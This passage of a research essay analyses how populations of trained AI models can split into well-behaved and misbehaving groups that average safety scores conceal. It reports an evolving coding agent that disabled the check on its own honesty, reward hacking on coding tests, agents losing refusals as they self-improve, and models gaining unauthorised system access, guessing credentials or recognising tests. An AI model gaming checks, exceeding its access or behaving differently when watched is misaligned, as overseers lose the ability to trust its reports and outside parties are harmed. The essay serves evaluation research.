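In a league, agents with different roles train against each other. The best-known example is DeepMind's AlphaStar, which in 2019 reached Grandmaster level, the top rank for human players, in the strategy game StarCraft II. Its main agents practised against themselves and the rest of the league, with a focus on the opponents that beat them most often. Main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the current main agents, while league exploiters looked for them in the whole league. The developers regularly added frozen copies of the agents as further opponents, and training produced almost 900 distinct players.

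A league creates some negative frequency dependence. The more the main agents rely on one strategy, the more an exploiter gains by countering it, and the gain disappears once the main agents learn to defend against the counter. But the groups lasted mainly because the designers had assigned them. An exploiter could not replace a main agent by winning more games, and frozen players remained however badly they did. The result was a large collection of strategies.

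PopuLoRA applies a similar idea to language models, using teachers and students. A teacher that sets an unusual kind of problem may do well until the students learn to solve it, which would favour rare teachers. Teachers and students do not compete with each other for places in the population. Castanyer and colleagues point out that such populations need little extra memory, because many adapters of tens of megabytes each can share one base model of tens of gigabytes. A developer could therefore keep every member for separate testing.

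### Learners that compete for niches

The methods above build variety into the search. Li (2026), in *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations*, tested whether competition alone can turn identical learners into specialists. Eight learners made forecasts in six domains, including weather, air quality and cryptocurrency prices. Each domain switched between four or six regimes, such as clear, cloudy, rainy and extreme weather, and the learners chose from five methods. In each round, only the learner with the best result updated its beliefs about which methods work and increased its "affinity" for the current regime. In the main experiments, learners also received a bonus in their highest-affinity regime.

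Li measured specialisation with an index that is 0 if a learner's affinity is spread evenly over the regimes and 1 if it is all on one. After 500 rounds, the index averaged 0.75 with the bonus, 0.33 without it, and 0.13 for learners that chose methods at random. With four regimes, a learner would get these scores if it had about 92%, 70% and 53% of its affinity on one regime and the rest split evenly among the other three.

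Li concludes that competition causes specialisation and that the bonus only accelerates it. The result without the bonus supports the first claim. But removing the bonus eliminates about two thirds of the excess over random learners, and longer runs would be needed to show whether the gap eventually closes. The index also measures each learner separately, so a population of eight learners devoted to the same regime would score 1. The specialists in a population collectively used 87% of the available methods on average, which is better evidence of a division of labour.

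The theory behind the experiment resembles reward sharing, since learners that favour the same regime divide its value between them. Li infers that if there are more learners than regimes, no two learners can have identical preferences in equilibrium. The proof does not support this, because it reduces the number of competitors in a regime when a newcomer arrives, when it should increase it. Suppose eight learners occupy four equally valuable regimes, two in each. Each learner gets half of a regime's value and would get only a third by moving, so none has a reason to. Such competition would settle into four groups of two, with the number of groups depending on the number of regimes.

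### Vision models under different routing rules

Models can also specialise because they learn from different data. Davtyan, Acuaviva and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Specialization in Populations of Self-Supervised Collaborative Vision Experts*, trained four initially identical models on about 36,000 unlabelled images from six sources: aerial photographs, street scenes, faces, flowers and two collections of robot scenes. The models had to predict the hidden 70% of each image. A routing rule determined which model learned from which image.

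The specialisation index in the table measures how strongly the best model for an image depends on the image's source, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (the strongest possible relation). The other columns give the scores of the best and worst models for each image, averaged over all images. A score is the share of hidden patches whose true content is among the five closest matches to the model's prediction.

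| Routing rule | Specialisation | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no routing | – | 0.653 | 0.653 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.650 | 0.634 |
| Groups of similar images | 0.96 | 0.678 | 0.535 |
| One learned router | 0.79 | 0.678 | 0.533 |
| A router for each model | 0.93 | 0.672 | 0.546 |
| A router for each model, and models can help each other | 0.93 | 0.668 | 0.568 |

Two of the experiments each remove one condition for a lasting split. Random routing gave every model an equal share of the images but no pressure to differ from the others, and the models barely specialised. In the other experiment, Davtyan and colleagues removed a penalty that discourages routers from using some models much more than others. Within four passes through the training data, the routers had converged on a single model, which became the best on 90% of the images. Without the penalty, a model's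 early lead reinforces itself. The penalty counters this by acting like negative frequency dependence, because the more images a model already receives, the less a router gains by sending it another.

The models again formed more than two groups. With a router for each model, the six image sources fell into three pairs, each with its own specialist, and the fourth model was almost idle. No model copied another, so the groups arose from learning rather than from differences in reproduction. Where models could help each other, a randomly chosen model working alone scored 0.618, compared with 0.653 for the single generalist, so an evaluator tracking average ability would have seen it fall as the models specialised.

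### The Darwin Gödel Machine

None of the experiments so far involved misbehaviour. The Darwin Gödel Machine is the search that comes closest to a harmful minority, as one of its coding agents defeated a test of its own reliability.

About half of the agents generated in the main coding experiment could still edit code, so they stayed in the archive permanently. Any agent with a less than perfect score has some chance of becoming a parent, so the search can return to weaker agents that turn out to be useful starting points. When Zhang and colleagues always chose the best agent as the parent instead, the final score on a set of real software problems was 39.7%, compared with 50.0% under the usual rule.

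The usual rule's penalty for having many children does little to help rare types, because the children start with no children of their own. In the earlier example, an agent solves half the tasks and has nine children. If the children are exactly like it, its own weight is 0.05 but each child's is 0.5, so the family's total is 4.55. A lone, childless agent of another type with the same score has a weight of 0.5. The family of ten is therefore about nine times as likely to supply the next parent, and the rare type has almost no advantage per agent. The rare type survives because the archive never deletes it, although its share can keep shrinking. Intermediate agents survive for the same reason.

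In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues directed the search at a fault in the underlying language model. In very long conversations, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its results as ordinary text without running the tool. In one example, it reported that software tests had all passed when it had not run them. Each agent attempted three tasks, and an automatic check of its logs awarded up to 1 point per task for avoiding invented tool use. An agent that avoided it could earn up to 1 more point for using real tools throughout. The final score was the average over the three tasks. The agents could not see the checking code.

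The search ran for 150 rounds. Agent 96 reached 1.67, the second-highest score. Its ancestors had improved the records of tool use and then tried several remedies, such as deleting invented results from the output. Agent 114 reached the maximum of 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage. Its change stopped the check from working properly, despite an instruction that should have prevented this, and did not solve the problem.

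The measurement was wrong for agent 114, so reporting each agent's score instead of an average would not have helped. A table of individual results would have ranked it first, ahead of the agent that had made honest progress, and a search for the worst score in the archive would have missed it. Agent 114's code, which the archive preserves along with the agent's ancestry, exposed the problem.

One such agent does not show that the population had split. Zhang and colleagues found that agents interfered with the check more often when they could see the checking code, but do not report how many others did so. It is also unclear whether the behaviour could have spread. In the main experiments, agents with perfect scores could not become parents. If the same rule applied here, agent 114 would have stayed in the archive without further descendants, while an agent that cheated its way to a slightly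 lower score could have had many.

### Safety before and after self-improvement

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) give broader evidence in *Your Agent May Misevolve* that agents can become less safe as they improve themselves. They call this "misevolution" and tested for it in four parts of an agent: the weights of its language model, its memory, its tools and its workflow (the sequence of steps it follows).

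All four routes produced unsafe behaviour. Every model tested became less safe after training on data it had generated. A coding agent refused 99.4% of harmful requests at first, but only 54.4% after accumulating lessons from its earlier work. Agents built on eight different language models acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average when they created tools and later reused them. An automated search for a better coding workflow reduced the refusal rate from 36.3% to 5.6%. The winning workflow generated three answers and selected among them, and it sometimes chose a harmful answer because that answer was more detailed.

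These rates are averages over test cases. Shao and colleagues report some results separately for each language model, such as unsafe tool use ranging from 56% to 76%, but they do not compare many copies of one agent that have evolved separately. A refusal rate of 54.4% is therefore the share of test requests that one agent system refused, and does not show that about half of a population of agents had stopped refusing.

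One of their experiments suggests how separate copies might diverge. A customer-service agent behaved steadily for more than 50 rounds and then suddenly became unsafe. According to its logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and begun to associate refunds with high ratings. If twenty copies of this agent served different customers, some might have such an experience and others not, which could produce two groups without any selection. By contrast, models that trained on their own data became less safe gradually, so copies of them might stay closer together.

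### Which searches could keep a harmful minority

Reward sharing comes closest to meeting the conditions for a lasting split into two groups. It gives rare types an advantage, and if the score has two peaks, members between the peaks do worse than those near either one. Novelty reward also favours rare types, but it favours unusual intermediates as much as unusual extremes. MAP-Elites, leagues and the Darwin Gödel Machine can all preserve a harmful type for as long as the search runs, mainly because they reserve a place for it.

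However, these methods would maintain a split in misbehaviour only if the differences they preserve include misbehaviour or something that accompanies it.

The experiment on invented tool use is the only one here that measured a safety-related trait in every member of an evolving population. Zhang and colleagues show each agent's score in a diagram of the archive. But selection also targeted that score, and at least one agent had learned to game it, so the diagram cannot show how many agents still invented their results.

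## Two clusters of models from random seeds alone

Training runs that differ only in their random seed can fall into two clusters, even though no run copies another and nothing selects among them. Researchers have shown this clearly for some abilities, such as adding long numbers. Evidence about misbehaviour is much scarcer because few safety studies publish results for more than a handful of seeds.

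### Models that either learn a skill or fail

Zhao and colleagues trained small language models from scratch to count and to add, using 250 seeds at each model size for counting and 200 for addition. They trained the addition models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. The smallest models all failed. At many larger sizes the results formed two clusters, with some models usually adding the longer numbers correctly and others mostly failing. The change from one cluster to two was abrupt, and in one series of experiments it occurred at three layers.

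Training hundreds of large models from scratch would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 language models. They reset the final attention layer and the output layer to random values, then continued training on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question. They did this 80 times for each mixture they tried.

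When 5% of the data was multiple-choice questions, most of the half-billion-parameter models scored close to 0%. At 10%, one cluster stayed near 0% and another scored 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 models scored around 25% or higher. Guessing earns about 25%, so a score near zero means a model did not answer in the required format. The two clusters therefore reflect whether a model had learned the format more than what it knew.

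The models with 1.5 billion parameters split into two clusters when multiple-choice data made up less than 10% of the mixture, but not at 10%, where all of them scored around 25% or more. Greater size therefore changed the conditions for a split but did not rule one out. All the models of one size began with mostly identical weights, so they are only a stand-in for models trained separately from the beginning.

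### Why the average changes smoothly

Suppose that a share p of runs succeed with an average score of s, and the rest fail with an average score of f. The average over all runs is

mean = ps + (1 − p)f.

If successful runs score 90% and failed runs 5%, the mean rises gradually from 30.5% to 43.3% to 56% as the probability of success, p, goes from 0.30 to 0.45 to 0.60. But the most common result jumps from 5% to 90% when p passes one half, and a researcher who trains one model at each size may see the same jump at almost any size.

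Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in the addition experiments. The share of successful runs and their average score mostly rose gradually with model size, while the most common score jumped. In the counting experiments, widening the models lowered the average at first because fewer runs succeeded, although the successful runs kept improving.

The scoring method could in principle create such clusters. An addition counts as wrong if any digit is wrong. If a model's errors on 40 digits are independent, it scores 67% when it gets each digit right 99% of the time, but only 13% when it gets each right 95% of the time. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with loss, a continuous measure that falls as a model assigns more probability to the correct output, and the clusters remained. For the smaller Qwen model at the 10% mixture, Hartigan's dip test rejected the hypothesis that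 the losses on multiple-choice questions had a single peak (p < 0.001). At the 5% mixture, loss separated clusters among low-scoring models that accuracy had grouped together.

The distribution of loss on the training text, by contrast, had one smooth peak across 80 seeds. A developer who monitored only the loss could not have told that the models differed so sharply in a particular skill.

### Competing solutions

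Zhao and colleagues propose that the clusters arise because different solutions compete for a model's limited capacity, and that the initial weights and the order of the data influence which one the model learns. Their clearest case is a grammar task in which a model turns statements into questions. The model can learn the correct rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb to the front of the sentence, or a simpler, wrong rule, which moves whichever auxiliary comes first.

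Both rules turn "The dog will chase the cat that can swim" into "Will the dog chase the cat that can swim?" But the correct rule turns "The dog that can swim will bark" into "Will the dog that can swim bark?", while the wrong one gives "Can the dog that swim will bark?" All the training questions were like the first example, so both rules fitted them perfectly. Other sentences in the training data, which the model only had to copy, indirectly supported one rule or the other.

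The test used only sentences for which the two rules give different answers, so a model would score 100% if it always applied the correct rule and 0% if it always applied the wrong one. When 90% of the copied sentences favoured the correct rule, models with three layers formed a single group at around 70%, because they applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. A few runs still learned the wrong rule when all the copied sentences favoured the correct one.

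Vision models show signs of the same pattern. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, fine-tuned pretrained models to judge whether two objects in an image are identical. In two of their set-ups, the models did very well on new objects of the kind used in training, but results on other kinds of object depended on the seed. One seed out of five did far worse than the rest in one set-up, and two out of five did in the other. The paper calls this "bimodal", but five runs per set-up are weak evidence of two clusters.

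### Image classifiers with a single peak

Most evidence from ordinary image classification suggests that models trained from different random seeds form a single cluster. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained 500 networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, until their accuracy stopped improving. Their accuracies formed one narrow peak, with a mean of 90.70%, a standard deviation of 0.20 points and a range from 90.14% to 91.41%. A further 10,000 shorter runs also had similar accuracies, although the best and worst were 1.8 points apart.

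Even this variation may come mostly from which images happen to be in the test set. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) ran the same CIFAR-10 training 60,000 times and split the test images into two halves. The quarter of networks that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other.

Jordan explains this by showing that a network's errors on different images are nearly independent. In one example, 36.2% of networks classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two results were independent, 21.97% would get both right, and 21.83% did. Independent errors alone would give test scores a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed standard deviation was 0.149. The small excess implies that the networks' true accuracy varies by only about 0.033 points.

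There were two exceptions. The first was BERT-Large, an older language model known to be unstable in fine-tuning. When Jordan fine-tuned it, true accuracy varied by about 2.1 points, ten times as much as for the smaller BERT-Base. The second was test data unlike the training data. A thousand networks trained on ImageNet photographs had an estimated standard deviation in accuracy of 0.034 points on similar photographs and 0.257 points on sketches. That is a large relative increase, but it is still far smaller than the gap between 0% and 100% in the grammar task.

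Jordan does not explain why a change in the test data increases the variation, but the grammar task suggests one answer. Training penalises errors on familiar inputs, so every successful run has to behave similarly on them. But training does not distinguish between rules that agree on all the training data, which may disagree on other inputs.

Runs are also more likely to form two clusters when one rule decides many answers at once. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and each run has a 30% chance of getting each question wrong. If the errors are independent, scores gather around 70% with a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points. If a single rule decides all 1,000 answers, about 70% of runs score 100% and the rest score zero. A split in misbehaviour is therefore most likely where one learned disposition controls a model's conduct in many situations and the training data do not determine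 which disposition it learns.

### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model misbehave broadly, seems a natural place to look for such a disposition. In the first demonstration, published in 2025, fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code led it to give answers on unrelated subjects that expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world.

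Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied why emergent misalignment is uneven. Most of the variation they examined was between questions, not between runs. A misaligned model's average harmlessness score could be 73 out of 100 on one question and 99 on another. To look for an alternative outcome of training, they also fine-tuned a Qwen model on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules, and checked whether any run learned the advice at least as well as another but remained better aligned.

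With 24 test questions, the largest such gap was 16 to 17 points. With the largest question sets, of 200 and 320 questions, it was between 1.5 and 4.1 points. Much of the apparent difference between runs therefore seems to have come from using too few questions, as in Jordan's image tests. The runs did not divide into a well-aligned group and a badly aligned one, and alignment generally worsened as the model fitted the bad advice more closely. This is evidence against two clusters for one model and one dataset, but it comes from varying the schedule, and a large set of seeds could still contain a rare exception.

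Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report results for each seed in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, but they used only two seeds per model. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, then scored the models' answers to 240 prompts for alignment on a scale from 0 to 10. The table shows how much lower the insecure-code version scored. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

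| Model | One seed | Other seed | Gap between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06* | 4.42* | 1.36 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02* | 1.21* | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06* | 1.07 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29* | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00* | 0.66 |

The other seven models showed no significant effect with either seed. The paper describes three models as inconsistent because only one of their two runs passed the significance test. The figures fit a continuous spread at least as well as a split between aligned and misaligned runs. DeepSeek-V3.1 has the widest gap, yet it was clearly misaligned both times, and Llama's non-significant 0.99 is almost the same size as Qwen3-235B's significant 1.02.

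Other studies of fine-tuning have the same limitation. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained five versions of each combination of model and dataset. Fine-tuning made the models more harmful in every case, and in the most extreme example all five versions had similar harmfulness scores, ranging from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) plots three seeds for each fine-tuned version of GPT-4o. If one run in ten turned out badly, a sample of three seeds would include no bad runs 73% of the time, and a sample of five would include none 59% of the time.

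### Reward hacking that starts at different times

Studies of reward hacking, where a model earns a high training reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, sometimes use more seeds. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 reinforcement-learning runs in which small Qwen models practised programming problems. In most runs, the model could supply its own version of the function that tested its answers. The paper recorded the onset of hacking, defined as the first training step at which at least half the sampled answers were hacks.

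Eight of the training recipes had ten runs each, with different seeds, and the onset varied considerably between seeds. Using five runs of a recipe to predict the median onset of the other five gave an average error of 24%.

Differences in timing can make a population look divided for a while. Suppose each run goes from almost no hacking to almost constant hacking within 20 steps, with the midpoint falling anywhere between steps 100 and 200. If a developer stops every run at step 150, about 40% of the models will hack nearly all the time, about 40% hardly ever, and the rest will be in between. By step 220, every model would be hacking. Emergent misalignment can also start at different times. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment, the last safe checkpoint for Qwen3-235B was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other.

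Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *HACKTRACE* that when they trained a coding model without a penalty for cheating, shortcuts made up 82% to 91% of the solutions that passed the visible tests. These figures are pooled across runs, so they do not show whether the model mostly avoided shortcuts in any single run.

### A thousand agents in a maze

The fullest seed-by-seed record of a safety-related trait comes from much simpler agents. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to reach a yellow line in a small maze. They were studying goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues a goal its designer did not intend. At test time the maze contained two other objects, such as a yellow gem and a red line, and the researchers counted how often each agent reached each object first.

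In the first 100 runs, most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, although several had no preference. When the line was green, many agents preferred it, while others still preferred the gem. This happens because agents receive images as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow appears in both the red and green channels, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either, and training favours neither.

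The solutions compete here, but the agents did not form two clean clusters, because an agent can also use both channels. When the researchers made agents choose between a red line and a green line, roughly equal numbers preferred each, but many agents had no strong preference.

The experiment also produced rare outliers. Among 512 agents trained to find a white line, exactly one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. This agent would be a misbehaving minority if its preference were harmful, but an evaluator who looked only for two clusters could overlook it because a single agent does not make a second peak.

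### Distinguishing chance from selection

Chance alone can produce two clusters, so finding them in a population does not show that disruptive selection occurred. To attribute a split to selection, a researcher would need to train a second set of models with the same settings but without copying or selection. If those models divide in similar proportions, chance in training is enough to explain the split.

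Changes in cluster sizes over time can also help show whether selection is acting. Without selection, a new run's chance of joining a cluster doesn't depend on how common that cluster already is. If rare types have an advantage, a cluster that shrinks by chance tends to recover.

Xu and colleagues compared copying learners with independent ones, which was the right design, and selection made the models more alike. Selection could therefore remove a split that chance had created, though the group that remained might not be the better one.

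For example, two of eight six-layer grammar models could learn the wrong rule before population-based training begins copying models. If the score uses only ambiguous sentences, it does not distinguish the two kinds of model, so the wrong rule has a one-in-four chance of taking over the population.

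## What an average score conceals

Two populations of models can have the same average rate of misbehaviour but pose very different risks. Suppose two populations of 100 models both have an average rate of 5%. In population A, every model misbehaves in 5% of its tests. In population B, 90 models never misbehave and the other ten misbehave in half of their tests.

### Variance between models and within them

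Pick a model at random, call its misbehaviour rate p, and test it once. Score the result as 1 if the model misbehaves and 0 if it doesn't. The variance of that score has two parts:

total variance = variance of p between models + average of p(1 − p) within models.

The first part reflects differences between models, and the second reflects chance variation between tests of the same model. The parts are 0 and 0.0475 in A, and 0.0225 and 0.025 in B, so both populations total 0.0475. The standard deviation between models is the square root of the first part, which is 0 in A and 0.15 in B.

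Because the totals are equal, one test per model cannot tell the populations apart. If an evaluator draws 100 models from very large populations with these proportions and tests each once, the number of misbehaviours has exactly the same distribution in both cases, with an average of five. (If the evaluator instead tests each of the original 100 models once, the total varies slightly less in B, but a single total gives almost no information about that.)

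A second test of the same model is much more informative. A model that misbehaved the first time has a 5% chance of doing so again in A and a 50% chance in B. After 20 tests per model, about 36 models in A would never have misbehaved, and the worst would usually have done so four or five times. In B, 90 models would never have misbehaved, and the other ten would have done so about ten times each.

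| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean misbehaviour rate | 5% | 5% |
| Median misbehaviour rate | 5% | 0% |
| Standard deviation between models | 0 | 0.15 |
| Chance that a random model misbehaves at least once in ten tests | 40% | 10% |
| Chance that a random model misbehaves in all ten | About 1 in 10 trillion | About 1 in 10,000 |

The safer population differs between the last two rows. If one lapse is enough to cause harm, such as leaking a password, a random model from A is four times as likely to cause it over ten tasks. If the harm requires misbehaving every time, such as hiding the same fault from ten successive inspections, a random model from B is a billion times as likely to cause it. (The probabilities are 0.05¹⁰ for A and 0.1 × 0.5¹⁰ for B, assuming each model's results are independent from test to test.) Reporting the median instead of the mean would be worse,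 because the median model in B never misbehaves.

### When the difference matters

Suppose first that a developer picks one model to release. If the developer picks by coding score, and coding ability is unrelated to misbehaviour, B carries a 10% risk of releasing a model that misbehaves half the time. The risk is higher if misbehaviour improves the score, as cheating on coding tests can. But if the developer also tests candidates for misbehaviour, B is the better population to choose from, because 90 of its models never misbehave, whereas every model in A misbehaves at least 5% of the time. Ten tests would expose one of B's bad models 1,023 times out of 1,024.

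A developer who releases a random member faces the same expected rate of 5% in either population, but in B the actual rate will be either 0% or 50%. A developer could end up releasing a random member by testing one model, retraining from scratch with the same recipe and releasing the new model without repeating the tests. In B, the second model would have a 10% chance of being bad even if the first had tested clean.

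If the developer deploys all 100 models and gives each 1,000 tasks, both populations produce about 5,000 incidents. In A, each model causes about 50, so withdrawing any ten models would still leave about 4,500. In B, ten models cause all the incidents, about 500 each. Their users bear all the harm, and withdrawing those ten models would leave no incidents.

The difference also affects safeguards in which one model checks another's work. Suppose harm occurs only if both the worker and the reviewer misbehave. If the reviewer is a copy of the worker, harm occurs in 0.25% of tasks in A and 2.5% in B. Using a different member of B as the reviewer reduces B's figure to about 0.23%.

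Finally, the models may serve as parents for the next generation. Selection cannot change the average rate in A, because its members are all alike. In B, if the misbehaving models leave 20% more copies than the others, they grow from 10% of the population to about half in 12 generations, and the average rate rises from 5% to 25%. If the developer copies only models with clean records, the average rate falls to almost zero in one generation.

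### Testing the released model

Developers test the model they release rather than the average of a population. When they release only one model, this is a good answer to the worry about hidden minorities. A model that misbehaves in half of the relevant tests would pass 20 of them about one time in a million, and users have no reason to care about bad models that the developer discarded.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes tests of the final version unless it states otherwise. Testing the final version leaves several gaps.

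Unreleased models can also do harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. One of the four cases involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Tests of the released version could not have prevented that incident, because it happened before the release.

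A product may also use more than one model. When a safety classifier blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an older model may answer instead. On one benchmark of attacks on AI agents, this happened in 23% of attempts overall and about half of those involving coding. Anthropic tested the combination and found it slightly less well aligned than the new model alone, because the older models answered some requests that the new one would have refused. Assessing this product therefore requires testing the models together.

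Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) quotes results from the system card for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, internal evidence indicated that the model was treating the situation as a test and letting this affect a substantive choice. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment results can show. Running more tests on the released model does not solve this problem if the model recognises all of them.

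The reply also applies only to one model, not to the method that produced it. A developer who wants to know whether the next training run will be safe needs results from several runs.

### What published safety figures average

Recent safety reports contain many averages, most of them over scenarios or over repeated attempts by a single model. Of the five examples in the table, the first three come from Anthropic's system card, the fourth from OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, and the last from a UK AI Security Institute test that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reviews.

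| Model and behaviour | What the figure covers |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, misaligned behaviour in an automated audit | About 4,100 investigations based on about 2,100 scenarios |
| Mythos 5.1, refusal of malicious coding requests | 61 requests, ten attempts each |
| Fable 5.1, obeying instructions planted by an attacker | 40 coding scenarios, 200 attempts each |
| GPT-6 Astra, more serious misaligned behaviour | More than 54,000 simulated coding tasks |
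| Mythos 5, unsanctioned actions | 43 attempts at one hacking challenge |

None of the five is an average over training runs. The error bars on Anthropic's audit scores show how precisely the audit measured one trained model, not how much another run of the same recipe might differ. Xu and colleagues' figures for their best-ranked and worst-ranked members come closer to showing that variation, but only for capability.

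Each figure describes a single model, but it can still hide a minority of scenarios in which that model behaves badly, because the arithmetic of A and B also works with scenarios in place of models. Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the malicious coding requests, so it failed to refuse in about 59 of 610 attempts. It might have complied about one time in ten with every request, or nearly every time with six requests and never with the rest. In the second case, a malicious user who found one of the six could get the model to comply nearly every time.

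OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, Sol. That could mean that misbehaviour halved in every kind of task, or that it disappeared from some and stayed the same in others.

The figures for planted instructions are more informative because Anthropic gives two. An attacking program from the security company Gray Swan succeeded in 9.26% of its attempts against Fable 5.1 without additional detection tools, and it succeeded at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable and all the attempts independent, the chance of all 200 attempts failing in a given scenario would have been less than one in 200 million. They all failed in nine scenarios, so the vulnerability must have been concentrated in the other 31.

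The gap between models can also depend on which of the two figures is used. Against Claude Opus 5, 2.68% of attempts succeeded, less than a third of the rate against Fable 5.1, but the attacker succeeded at least once in 27 scenarios, compared with 31 for Fable 5.1. Neither figure shows how often attempts succeeded in the worst scenario. Fable 5.1's result could come from every attempt succeeding in three scenarios and about five succeeding in each of the other 28.

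### Rare scenarios with frequent failures

A model with a low overall rate of misbehaviour can still misbehave every time in some situations. A small share of Mythos 5.1's training tasks opened on a login screen without giving the model a password, and some of them accidentally rewarded it for guessing one. Anthropic then tested the model on login screens in environments without this fault. It tried to guess the credentials in 100% of attempts, and in about 20% it also tried more serious ways around the restrictions.

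A classifier for credential misuse flagged only 0.43% of episodes across all of Mythos 5.1's training, and none in a set of older training environments. It counted only clear-cut cases, so its figures are not directly comparable with the 100%. But they show how easily an average over many kinds of task could make a near-certain failure look rare. Every Claude model on general release that Anthropic tested also tried to guess the credentials, so the behaviour was not confined to a minority of models.

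An average could have hidden the UK AI Security Institute's result in the same way. In nine of 43 attempts at the hacking challenge, or 21%, Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. If the challenge had been one of 100 equally weighted scenarios and the model had taken no such actions in the other 99, its average rate would have been 0.2%.

The four incidents involving unauthorised access were also concentrated in tests built by one outside partner. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe, so the overall rate was less than one in 100 million. But most of the other transcripts probably gave the model no comparable opportunity, so the rate is very weak evidence of what would happen if another test had the same configuration error.

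The automated audit is especially prone to this dilution. One AI model probes Mythos 5.1 in a simulated scenario, and another scores the transcript on several dozen dimensions, whether or not they suit the scenario. For example, the second model scores conversations about personal finance for harmful sexual content. If a model scored 10 out of 10 for a harmful behaviour in 40 of the 4,100 investigations and 1 in the rest, its average would be about 1.09. Anthropic warns that the absolute scores are often hard to interpret and recommends using them mainly to compare models.

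Reporting the share of transcripts that score above a threshold preserves more information than reporting the average. An average of 3 on a scale from 1 to 10 could mean that every transcript scored 3, or that 22% scored 10 and the rest scored 1. The share scoring at least 6 would be zero in the first case and 22% in the second. The 43% figure for evaluation awareness in Mythos 5.2 is such a share.

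Anthropic also uses a worst-case measure for some tests. In one, the model has to complete a harmful side task without arousing a monitor's suspicion. Anthropic tried many system prompts and reported the result for the one that made the model stealthiest, averaged over 24 tasks. This keeps weak prompts from diluting the result, but the result is still an average over tasks.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats pervasive misalignment and misalignment that appears only in certain contexts as separate risks. Anthropic acknowledges that the second may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Some behaviours may also be too rare to measure well with any practical number of tests, which Anthropic describes as an inherent limitation of behavioural evaluations.

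### How much information one number loses

Researchers criticised average scores well before the current concern about misaligned agents. In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) described a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy, but misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin and only 0.8% of men with lighter skin. Its overall accuracy would have been much higher if everyone in the test set had had light skin.

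Burnell and colleagues recommended breaking results down by features that might affect performance and publishing the result for every test item. An earlier survey had found that only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their evaluation results. Burnell and colleagues also advised reporting each run separately when researchers train a system several times to compare settings. An evaluator would need the same separate results to find a minority of bad models. They cautioned that dividing data into many small groups can produce differences by chance, so researchers should choose important groups in advance where possible and correct for multiple comparisons.

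The model with the best average score can be the worst one for some people. Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) trained thousands of models on data from one setting, such as chest X-rays from one hospital, and tested them on data from another. According to MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, a model that did best on average in the first setting could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the new data. High average performance at the second hospital hid the failures. For example, some chest X-ray models with better overall accuracy did worse on patients with an enlarged central chest cavity.

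The researchers used an algorithm that searched for groups of cases in which the usual ranking of models was reversed, so their percentages show that large groups of this kind exist, but not how often an evaluator would find a reversal in a group chosen beforehand. They also separated out cases that were hard to classify, which makes it less likely that difficulty alone explains the result. MIT EECS attributes the reversals to misleading patterns in the training data, such as a mark that one hospital puts on its X-rays and another doesn't.

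The most direct evidence about misalignment comes from *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, in which Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built the EMERGE benchmark to examine what a single misalignment rate leaves out. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, producing 104 models. For each one, they calculated the usual rate, which is how often AI judges considered its answers to eight standard questions misaligned. They then used 3,202 test items to measure eight behaviours separately, including deception, sycophancy, discrimination and dangerous content.

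They expressed the change in each behaviour as a fraction of the largest possible increase:

change = (rate after fine-tuning − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

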